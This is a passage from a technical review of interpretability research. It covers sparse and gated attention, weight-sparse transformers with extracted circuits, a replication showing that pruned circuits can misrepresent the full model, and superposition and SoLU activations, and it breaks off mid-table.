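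### Keeping each hidden state close to its word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, had already proposed a remedy for this mixing. A classifier has no reason to preserve the word at each position, so they added one. If eₜ is the embedding of the word at position t and hₜ is the hidden state there, their penalty is

R = (1/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

They call this *tying*. To test its effect, they trained BiLSTM classifiers with and without it and then shuffled the attention weights.

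| Task | F1, ordinary | Drop after shuffling | F1, tied | Drop after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| News topic | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| Newsgroup topic | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 |
| IMDb reviews | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Type of anaemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 |

Tying made the predictions depend much more on the attention weights in most tasks, and it lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points. In an ordinary BiLSTM, nearly every hidden state by itself gave about the same prediction as the whole sentence, so almost any weights led to the same answer. With tying, states at neutral words stayed near the decision boundary. If one of four states scores 2 and the others score 0, attention of 0.9 on that state gives a total score of 1.8, while uniform attention gives 0.5.

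Tutek and Šnajder also tried two simpler remedies: appending each word's embedding to its hidden state, and adding the embedding to the state. On IMDb, adding it raised the estimated mutual information between words and states from 2.46 to 5.00, close to the 5.19 that tying achieved. Yet neither method made the model much more sensitive to its attention weights on that dataset. With appended embeddings, shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 14.0 points, compared with 13.4 for the ordinary model. A hidden state can fully encode its own word and still hold information about the rest of the review, whereas tying also limits what else the state can hold.

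The limit is soft, and it may weaken as layers are added. In preliminary tests on IMDb, replacing a tied model's attention with uniform weights lowered F1 by 56.2 points with one LSTM layer but by 7.6 with three. Tutek and Šnajder had not tuned the penalty for the deeper networks. They also lacked human annotations of the relevant words for most of their datasets, and they caution that the method is not foolproof. The shuffling test shows that the output depends on the attention weights, but it does not show that the most attended word is the reason for a given prediction.

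Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, later applied tying to a BiLSTM and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They measured how well different methods of scoring word importance agreed. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, the average correlation between methods rose from 0.66 to 0.88 in the BiLSTM and from 0.31 to 0.57 in DistilBERT. Task performance stayed about the same, partly because they chose the strongest penalty that kept F1 within 3 points of the ordinary model's. Agreement is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because several methods can make the same mistake.

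### Sharp attention to the wrong position

Liu and colleagues tested sparse attention on a task with a known correct attention pattern. In the *flip-flop* task, a model receives a series of instructions to write, ignore or read a bit, and each read must return the bit from the most recent write. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read", the answer is 0. A transformer can solve this by attending to the most recent write.

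Transformers trained on sequences of 512 symbols, in which about 80% of the instructions were "ignore", made occasional errors when tested on sequences in which 98% or 10% were. These errors varied unpredictably between training runs. An LSTM, a recurrent network, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

They tried *attention sharpening* as one remedy, which penalises spread-out attention weights. One version penalises the entropy of the weights, −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ, which is 0.69 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5 but 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. Another rewards a larger maximum weight. Sharpening reduced errors by about a factor of ten, but no setting removed them entirely. Adding the rarer kinds of sequence to the training data worked much better, and 6 of 25 runs then had no detectable errors.

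The attention patterns became cleaner. In a sharpened model with six layers of eight heads, one head matched the ideal pattern exactly. The match alone doesn't show that the model got its answers from that head, since 47 others were available.

Models with a single head in a single layer give clearer evidence, because information can move between positions only through that head. Liu and colleagues trained such models on a simplified version of the task. Some sharpened models attended to the latest write, as intended. Others put all their attention on an early write that a later one had replaced. On sequences longer than those in training, attention could also drift to irrelevant positions. These models did depend on their attention, and a sharp pattern made the source of the error visible, but they had not learned the right rule from sharpening.

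Without sharpening, a model could give its highest attention weight to the wrong position and still answer correctly. In those cases, the correct position contributed the most when contribution was measured using the vectors' lengths as well as the weights, as Kobayashi and colleagues recommend.

### Adding gates to a pretrained language model

Sharpening makes weights small, while gates make them zero. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added SPARTAN's gates to existing language models and continued training them. They call each query–key pair in a head an *edge*. Their method has four steps:

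1. For positions i and j, compute the probability of an open gate, pᵢⱼ = sigmoid(qᵢ · kⱼ), from the query and key the head already has. A dot product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and −5 gives 0.007.
2. Draw the gate Aᵢⱼ, which is 1 with probability pᵢⱼ and 0 otherwise. Multiply the softmax weight by it, so that the head delivers Σⱼ Aᵢⱼaᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the value vector. A smooth approximation to the random draw allows gradient-based training.
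3. Add up pᵢⱼ over all pairs and layers. This sum is the expected number of open edges, and it serves as the penalty.
4. Minimise the penalty while holding the language-modelling loss at or below a target τ.

The last step replaces the fixed penalty strength in most other methods. The training objective is

Σ pᵢⱼ + μ(L_task − τ)

where μ rises when the task loss is above the target and falls when it is below. Training therefore removes edges for as long as the model can afford it. An open edge costs the same whether its softmax weight is 0.9 or 0.01, so the model gains nothing from shrinking a weight and must close the gate.

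| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. The targets allow each model to be slightly worse than the original, with perplexity about 2% higher for GPT-2 and 4% higher for OLMo. In a 64-token text, a GPT-2 head keeps an average of about five of its 2,080 possible edges. Sparse OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a context of 8,192 tokens, the sparse and ordinary versions found hidden passages about equally well (91.9% and 91.8%).

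Some of the removed edges may have done little. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute still has to attend somewhere, and many GPT-2 heads attend to the first token. A gated head can switch off instead. The sparse GPT-2 gave the first token almost no attention from the sixth of its 12 layers on.

Draye and colleagues then searched for circuits, the sets of components responsible for particular behaviours. They ranked the components by counterfactual ablation, using a corrupted version of each prompt that has a different answer. They kept only the top-ranked components active and counted how many they needed to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

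To copy a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original. The 9 heads also had cleaner induction patterns. Across tasks such as identifying a person in a sentence or completing a range of years, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

A second analysis traced links between features, which are recognisable patterns in a model's activations. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the link between features for "large" and the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. This calculation treats the network as linear by holding its nonlinear parts fixed, so it estimates the heads' roles without testing them by intervention.

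### What the missing edges prove

A closed gate gives stronger evidence than a low attention weight, because a closed edge delivers none of its value vector. The model can therefore move content between positions only along open edges.

The one small exception is that closed positions can change how much an open position contributes, though they can't add content of their own. The gates act after the softmax, so closed positions still count in its denominator and affect the remaining weights. GPT-2 divides scores by 8 before the softmax, so an open position with a score of 8 gets a weight of 0.24 if 63 closed positions have scores of −16, but only 0.105 if they have scores of −8.

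The penalty also doesn't restrict what the open edges carry. One edge in GPT-2 carries a vector of 64 numbers, and training can pack more information into it as other edges close. The MLP layers can also take over some of the computation. The edge count limits the routes between positions, but not how complicated the computation is along each route or at each end.

The reduction in circuit size is less certain than the reduction in edges. Draye and colleagues switched off the components outside the circuit in two ways, by setting them to zero or to their average, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model. The two methods can give different results, so the ratios would be more convincing if they were reported separately for each method. Zeroing may also disrupt the sparse model less, because many of its heads already output nothing on most tokens.

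The search may be biased towards the sparse model. It ranks components one at a time, so when several heads can substitute for one another, each looks unimportant. If the original GPT-2 has more of this redundancy, its ranking will be less accurate and the circuit found will be larger than necessary. A small circuit can also misrepresent the model it comes from. These concerns make the exact ratios doubtful, but they probably don't fully explain the difference between 9 heads and 61.

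The sparse model's circuits also differ from the original's. On two tasks, the sparse and original GPT-2 shared only about 40–50% of their most important heads. Their individual edges overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this because they aim to reorganise the computation, not to preserve it. An auditor therefore can't use the sparse version to explain the original and would need the developer to deploy the sparse version.

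### Few edges and many influential words

Meister and colleagues found that sparse attention did not make models easier to interpret, judging by whether attention picked out the words that influenced the output. Draye and colleagues found that it did, judging by how many heads and edges they needed to reproduce a behaviour. Both findings can be true, because a model can have a small circuit even if many words influence its output.

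The two groups also applied sparsity in different places. Meister and colleagues made only the final attention layer of their BiLSTM sparse, after the recurrent encoder had already mixed information across words without restriction. Draye and colleagues gated attention in every layer, so the penalty limited this mixing throughout the model. The resulting attention pattern was easy to follow in a small transformer they trained to add two-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer first attended to the digits that had to be added, and in the next layer it attended to the carry only when there was one.

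In a deeper model, sparsity in every layer does not by itself limit which words can matter. If the first token passes information to the second in one layer, and the second passes it to the third in the next, the first affects the third without a direct edge. Lei and colleagues count such paths by multiplying the layers' gate matrices:

P = (A_L + I) … (A₂ + I)(A₁ + I)

Here the identity matrix I represents the residual stream, which carries each position's own information forward, and Pᵢⱼ is the number of paths from position j to position i. SPARTAN penalises the total number of paths, and *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the same count to study which parameters affect which parts of a physical system. Draye and colleagues penalise only the edges in each layer.

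At five edges per head, the 12 heads in each layer of the sparse GPT-2 give each token in a 64-token text slightly less than one incoming edge on average. If these edges were evenly spread, the number of paths into a position would almost double at every layer and exceed 1,000 after 12 layers. The real edges are spread unevenly, and some connect a token to itself, but 0.22% of the edges is clearly enough for most words to reach the final position.

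An experimenter could use the path count to test directly whether sparse attention identifies influential words. They could replace a word that has no path to the final position, check that the output barely changes, and then replace words that do have a path. If most words had a path, or if replacing many of the words with a path had no effect, the open edges would be a poor guide to which words the model used, even if its circuits needed few heads.

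## Sparse weights and the circuits extracted from them

Closing attention edges limits only where a model can move information, while setting most of its weights to zero limits what each open edge carries and what the MLP layers do with it. If a neuron has only a few connections, a person can hope to list them all and work out what the neuron does. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models this way and extracted a small circuit for each of 20 simple tasks.

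The starting point is *superposition*, the hypothesis that an ordinary, or dense, network approximates a much larger sparse one by spreading each concept over many neurons. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. Spreading a concept over ten neurons takes more connections than storing it in one, so limiting the number of connections should discourage this spreading.

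### Training with most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2 and learn to predict the next token of Python code. After every update, the training procedure keeps the entries of each weight matrix with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two, for example, the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. The optimiser still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a weight can become nonzero again if an update makes it one of the largest.

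All weights can be nonzero at the start of training, and a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights usually tightens over the first half. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. The limit sets how many connections survive, and training determines which ones. The procedure also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

A larger activation can't make up for a zero weight, just as it can't make up for a closed attention gate. The models do have one dense part, a table that turns the current token directly into scores for the next one. This table bypasses the sparse weights, but it is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't need to encode which tokens often follow which.

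### Pruning the model to one task

Even a sparse model has far more connections than any one task needs. To find the circuit for each of the 20 tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest part of the model that could still perform the task. Each task is a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

The circuit consists of nodes and edges. A *node* is one MLP neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value vector, or a read from or write to one channel (one of the numbers in the residual stream). An *edge* is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel gives three nodes and two edges. These units are much smaller than attention heads, which each contain many weights.

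The search learns a number τᵢ for each node i, which acts as a switch. With xᵢ for the node's activation and x̄ᵢ for its average over the training text, the pruned model uses

xᵢ if τᵢ > 0, and x̄ᵢ otherwise

Pruning thus mean-ablates every node it deletes. The model's weights stay fixed while the switches learn to minimise

L_task + c·k

where k is the number of nodes kept and c is the price of each one. A switch has no useful gradient because it jumps between two states, so the procedure substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve. Every prompt and every position share the same switches.

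The procedure then adjusts k until the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15, which is the loss of a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.86 on every prompt. Finally, the procedure fits a multiplier and an offset to the output scores, because the pruned models were often badly calibrated. Gao and colleagues write that it is unclear whether this step is principled.

### The string-closing circuit

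In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in four steps:

1. The embedding of the opening token writes to residual channels that differ between the two kinds of mark.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects a quotation mark. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it gives the type.
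3. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last position is constant, so the head attends to wherever the detector is high.
4. The head copies the type to the last position, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

Suppose the attention score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at the 19 other tokens. The softmax then gives the mark a weight of 0.89. If the type is +1 for double marks, −1 for single marks and 0 at other tokens, the head outputs +0.89 or −0.89, and the sign determines the answer.

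Some evidence for this account doesn't depend on pruning. Across the whole range of training text, one channel the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues picked this channel as an especially clear example, and other nodes respond to more than one thing. When they fixed the query at a constant value throughout the training text, the loss rose by only 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 in their zero-ablation baseline.

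The two neurons, the query–key pair and the value channel together have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may serve other purposes, but a person could check all 41 one by one.

A second circuit, which determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two, allowed a stricter test. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all earlier tokens, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, two open brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, which correctly indicates a nested list, but two in 40 tokens average 0.05, which is too low. The model should therefore close a long nested list with only one bracket. It should also close a flat list with two brackets if an earlier comment contains an unmatched open bracket.

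The full model made both mistakes. Lengthening the list also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Correct predictions about new inputs are good evidence that the circuit describes the full model, though this circuit is much harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217.

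### Circuit size, capability and cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted text equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges on average.

Part of this difference comes from measuring circuit size in edges. If a dense circuit keeps 10 channels and 10 neurons that read from them, all 100 connections between them count. A sparse circuit with the same 20 nodes has far fewer connections because most of the weights are zero. Having fewer connections still helps someone who has to interpret each one, but a lower edge count doesn't show that the sparse model uses fewer nodes.

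In a model of fixed size, allowing fewer nonzero weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, because training has more places to put each connection and each neuron needs fewer connections.

As another measure of simplicity, Gao and colleagues tested whether it was enough to know if each node in a circuit was on or off, by replacing every activation with one of two values. Wider models tended to tolerate this better, although the results were noisy. Allowing more nonzero weights also helped, even though it makes circuits larger. A model with the smallest circuits may therefore depend more on the exact values of its nodes.

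The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little work. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge in their November 2026 review. The OpenAI team doesn't expect models of this kind to ever match the efficiency of dense ones.

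### Sufficient and necessary, but for what?

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the string-closing circuit as both sufficient and necessary for its task. The circuit still performs the task when every other node is fixed at its average, and the model fails at the task when researchers delete only the circuit.

Passing both tests doesn't establish that the circuit's nodes play the same role in isolation as in the full model. Pruning selects circuits for sufficiency, so it would be surprising if they failed that test. The necessity test shows that the full model depends on these nodes, but not what they do in it.

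Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test. A stricter standard, *causal scrubbing*, requires the circuit to keep working when the deleted nodes take values from other, randomly chosen texts, and when researchers swap any two values that the explanation treats as equivalent. The circuits did not fully meet this standard.

They nevertheless considered mean ablation unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing a network into an unnatural state should harm its performance much more often than help it. This argument is reasonable for an ablation chosen in advance. But pruning searches through an enormous number of ablations for one with good results, so it can find the rare cases that help.

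### Bridges to dense models

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with *bridges*. Before each attention and MLP block, one learned map converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back.

One loss term rewards accurate translation. Others train hybrid runs to match the dense model's output. In a hybrid run, one model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates its activations, and the other model finishes the computation. With L places to switch, there are 2^L possible mixtures, and training covers only those with a single switch.

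The team then used a channel from the sparse model to edit a four-layer dense model. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string, calculated how the sparse model's channel for quote type would change if the string were single-quoted, and used the bridge to translate that change into an edit to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit made the dense model more likely to end the line `return True` with a colon, as if it were `while True`, but the effect was weaker.

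These edits changed the output in the predicted direction, which is better evidence than a correlation between the two models' activations. But the hybrid runs had trained the bridges to turn sparse activations into dense ones that produce the right output. The edits work partly because of that training, and the dense model may still compute the type of mark through a different circuit.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites a trained model's weight matrices using sparse factors, without training a second model. Zhang (2026) reports in *Sparse but Not Simpler* that this method also yields smaller circuits at equal fidelity.

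### A replication with misleading circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and pruned them on three tasks. In the first, the model completes sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach, he". In the second, it chooses a pronoun that matches the first of two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the third, it decides whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark.

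The main result mostly held. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the smaller circuits were not just a result of missing connections.

Drori's method differed by setting deleted nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. The simple pronoun task needed about 10 nodes with zero ablation and about 100 with mean ablation. A commenter on the post had generally found the opposite in other experiments, so the effect may depend on the models.

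Drori then looked for signs that the circuits misrepresented the full model, and found four.

**A circuit for a nonsense task.** Drori changed the correct answers in the simple pronoun task to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". The full model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still very few.

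A comment on the post suggests how this can happen. Suppose that after a female name, six nodes change the score of "when" relative to "is" by +2, −2, +1.5, −1.5, +1 and −1. These effects cancel, so the full model scores the two words equally. If pruning deletes the three negative nodes, "when" scores 4.5 higher than "is", and the deletions have created the behaviour that the circuit supposedly explains.

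**A missing attention pattern.** In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit for the simple pronoun task kept that head's value nodes but none of its query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. This worked because the remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. With eight tokens, the head would pass on an eighth of the name's signal and almost nothing else. In the full model, the head also carries information about other words, which equal attention would mix with the name's signal. Attending strongly to the name prevents this.

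Some nodes behaved differently in the extracted circuit than in the full model. One node was negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the full model. In the circuit, another node's activation at the end of the prompt indicated the gender of the first name, but in the full model it didn't depend on that name. A third distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Labelling these nodes by their behaviour in the circuit would therefore give a wrong account of what they do in the full model.

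**The wrong rule on new prompts.** In the task with two names, Drori pruned only on prompts whose names had opposite genders. Two rules give the right answer there, and they disagree when the names have the same gender:

| Prompt | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged … | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged … | him | her |

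The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender prompts, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times with the same settings but different random starts, and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many gave the correct pronoun a probability near 0 on same-gender prompts, which means they had followed the second rule, while others generalised correctly.

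These results show that a circuit can be small, readable and accurate on its task and still describe the model poorly. They don't show that the string-closing circuit is wrong. That circuit keeps its query and key nodes, and Gao and colleagues checked parts of it in the full model. Drori's models were also very small, and Drori acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful, though larger, circuits.

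Drori's evidence concerns whether pruning finds what a model does, which is a separate question from whether sparse training makes the model simpler. Drori writes that we can conclude little from it about whether sparse training is promising. Still, the 16-fold difference in circuit size depends on the pruning method, so faults in pruning make it less certain evidence that sparse training makes models simpler. Drori proposes finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then comparing sparse and dense models again.

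### How layer normalization can scale up a small remnant

Drori also investigated how so few nodes could produce such confident answers. Pruning removes most of what the nodes write to the residual stream, so the final layer normalization divides by a smaller number and scales up what remains. The same effect contributes to self-repair after a single head is removed, but it can be much larger with pruning.

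Suppose 40 nodes each write 0.1 in the direction that favours the correct answer, for a total of 4. The whole stream has length 20, mostly because of content unrelated to the task, and the output matrix multiplies the normalised value by 20. The full model's lead for the correct answer is then 20 × 4/20 = 4. Suppose pruning then keeps 4 of the 40 nodes and the stream shrinks to length 2.

| | Written towards the answer | Divided by | Lead in the scores | Probability of the answer |
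|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 40 nodes | 4.0 | 20 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| Circuit, 4 nodes, normal scaling | 0.4 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| Circuit, 4 nodes, scaling frozen | 0.4 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

With normal scaling, a tenth of the nodes reproduce the full model's answer exactly, although they supply only a tenth of the evidence. If the circuit must instead divide by the full model's value, its lead falls to 0.4, and it would need 19 such nodes to reach the target loss of 0.15.

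Drori tested this by recording the full model's scaling factors and forcing the circuits to use them. As expected, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. The new circuits handled same-gender prompts better in the model with 3,072 residual channels but worse in the model with 1,024.

Freezing the scale therefore removes only one of the ways a circuit can be misleading. The difference between the two models may also be partly luck. Drori chose the pruning settings once for each model and task, and all 100 runs shared them, so one unlucky choice could have affected every run.

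The multiplier that Gao and colleagues fit to the output scores could have the same effect as normalization. In the example with frozen scaling, a multiplier of 10 would turn the lead of 0.4 back into 4. A circuit's confidence can indicate how much of the model's evidence the circuit contains only if neither kind of rescaling is used.

### Deleting different subsets of the unused nodes

Pruning tests a circuit with every node outside it deleted at once. If those nodes are irrelevant, the output should also stay the same when only some of them are deleted. A comment on Drori's post therefore proposes deleting random subsets, or letting an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage.

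The adversary would quickly expose the nonsense circuit in the six-node example. Restoring all three negative nodes reduces the lead of "when" from 4.5 to 0. Restoring each with probability one half gives a lead that varies from run to run and averages 2.25. According to the comment, this test also makes it unnecessary to freeze layer normalization. The restored nodes write to the stream again, so a circuit can't depend on the stream being small.

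Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use the same idea to analyse a trained dense model. They split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple parts and learn which parts matter for each input. The output must stay nearly the same when the other parts are removed, whether at random or adversarially. If two parts cancel each other, the method must therefore count both as important, because removing only one would change the output, even though removing both would not.

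Removing unimportant parts at random raised their model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. An adversary that searched for harmful removals did more damage. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160, compared with 67.2 when all of the model's weight matrices were set to zero. The analysis held up fairly well against the 20-step search but failed against the 160-step one.

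Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is the right goal. A strong enough adversary can combine many tiny, meaningless effects into a large one and make even a faithful explanation fail. One proposal, in the comment on Drori's post, is to limit the adversary by making it choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of inputs. It remains unclear how strong an adversary a circuit should withstand.

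### Are the sparse models themselves simpler?

Sparse weights don't always make a model's decisions simpler. Zhang took a trained image classifier, removed 70% or 90% of its weights, and trained it further to recover accuracy. Zhang then extracted a circuit for each of 100 image classes, such as American alligator.

Zhang's method avoids several of the problems that Drori found. It rewards a circuit for reproducing the model's decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct labels. It compares circuits only at equal levels of agreement with their models. It also stops layer normalization from dividing by less than it would in the full model. Without this restriction, the sparser models' circuits looked smaller.

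With all three precautions, the sparse models' circuits were slightly larger than the dense model's. The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes on average, and those of the four main sparse models contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. The sparse models' circuits had about a third as many weights as the dense model's at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because weights were missing throughout the model.

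Zhang's result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because Zhang's model had already learned to classify images before it lost any weights. A model is more likely to organise its computation differently if the limit on how many weights it can use tightens while it learns. But Zhang's result confirms that a lower edge count can be a by-product of sparsity.

More direct evidence about sparse training comes from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They studied one weight at a time and did not search for circuits. For each nonzero MLP weight in their sample, they asked whether a short rule could describe when it matters across the model's whole training distribution:

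1. Set the weight to zero and find the positions in the text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write up to 100 short Python rules that describe those positions, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".
3. Restore the weight only where the rule applies, and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
4. Restore it only where the rule does *not* apply, and measure the same thing.

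If the rule is good, restoring the weight repairs nearly all of the damage in the third step and almost none in the fourth. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.341, that recovers 90% of the damage. If restoring it only at the other positions lowers the loss to 2.349, that recovers 10%. The score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9, and a weight needs at least 0.75 to pass. The rule may apply to at most half of all positions, so a random rule would score no more than about 0.5.

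The strictest version of the test uses ten new samples of text and requires the average score to be reliably high.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which were trained on the same stories. The share of weights with a reliable rule was over six times as large in the sparse model as in the dense one. The percentages exclude weights that are zero, so the sparse models' missing connections do not raise their percentages. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the models stayed the same.

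This is better evidence than circuit size that sparse training makes a model easier to interpret. Deleting one weight leaves the rest of the model intact, so researchers can't get the right answer by tuning a large set of deletions. Weights with a larger effect on the loss were also more likely to have a reliable rule. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect had one.

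Most of the nonzero weights still failed the strictest test. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. For example, a rule might specify that a weight matters at the word *import*, but not whether the weight helps predict the name of a module or suppresses some other continuation.

Some weights may fail only because the rules are too simple. One weight in the string-closing circuit keeps the model from predicting a closing mark while still inside a string. When a rule could refer only to the current token, the best score for this weight was −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim allowed rules to refer back up to eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

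## Shaping neurons and activations

A neuron with few connections is easier to trace, but it may still be *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An auditor can't tell from its activation alone which of the four is present. Some designers have therefore tried to shape the activations by making neurons compete, capping how many can be active at once, or adding a loss on what they encode.

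### More features than neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is the *superposition* hypothesis, which also motivated training with sparse weights. A layer in superposition stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is Korean", and a direction is a fixed pattern of activation across the neurons. Directions at right angles don't interfere, but a layer of n neurons has room for only n of them.

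*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. When all five features in a list were usually active, a network with two numbers kept only the two most important features. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, in overlapping directions.

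A small calculation shows why rarity matters. Suppose features A to E have directions 72° apart around a circle. To read a feature, the network projects the activation vector onto that feature's direction, subtracts 0.31, and replaces any negative result with zero.

| Active features | Reading for A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
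| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network misses both active features and detects one that is absent. But if each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, A and C occur together only once in 10,000 inputs, so the error adds little to the average loss. The same layout makes the neurons polysemantic. If the first neuron's axis points along A, its activation is 1 for A and 0.31 for B or E.

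Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks with a structural penalty on the sum of the absolute activations, R = Σ|hᵢ|. The networks then dropped their less important features, and their loss rose. These networks use the same matrix to store features and to read them back, so smaller activations also mean a smaller output. In an ordinary network, larger weights in the next layer could compensate for the smaller activations, which was Oskin's objection to penalties on unbounded values.

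Elhage and colleagues also expect that giving each feature its own neuron would greatly reduce performance in language models, where many features are extremely rare. A model may store facts about a person whose name appears less than once in a million tokens, and it doesn't have enough neurons to give one to every such person. The reduction might be smaller in an architecture that adds neurons without adding much computation.

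### Making neurons compete

A few months earlier, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had tried to discourage superposition by changing the architecture. An MLP normally applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Their replacement, SoLU, multiplies each value by its softmax share of the whole layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ)

Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). A value of 4 in one neuron, with zeros elsewhere, passes through almost unchanged at 3.8, but four neurons with a value of 1 come out at 0.25 each, and 1,000 such neurons at 0.001 each. A network can therefore send a strong signal more easily by giving a feature its own neuron than by spreading it over many.

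Used alone, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalization directly after it recovered almost all of the lost performance. At sizes up to 50 billion parameters, models with both performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

Unfortunately, the normalization also brings back features that SoLU has suppressed. The table shows how two features change as they pass through a layer of four neurons. Both start as vectors of length 4.

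| Stage | Feature in one neuron | Feature spread over four neurons |
|---|---|---|
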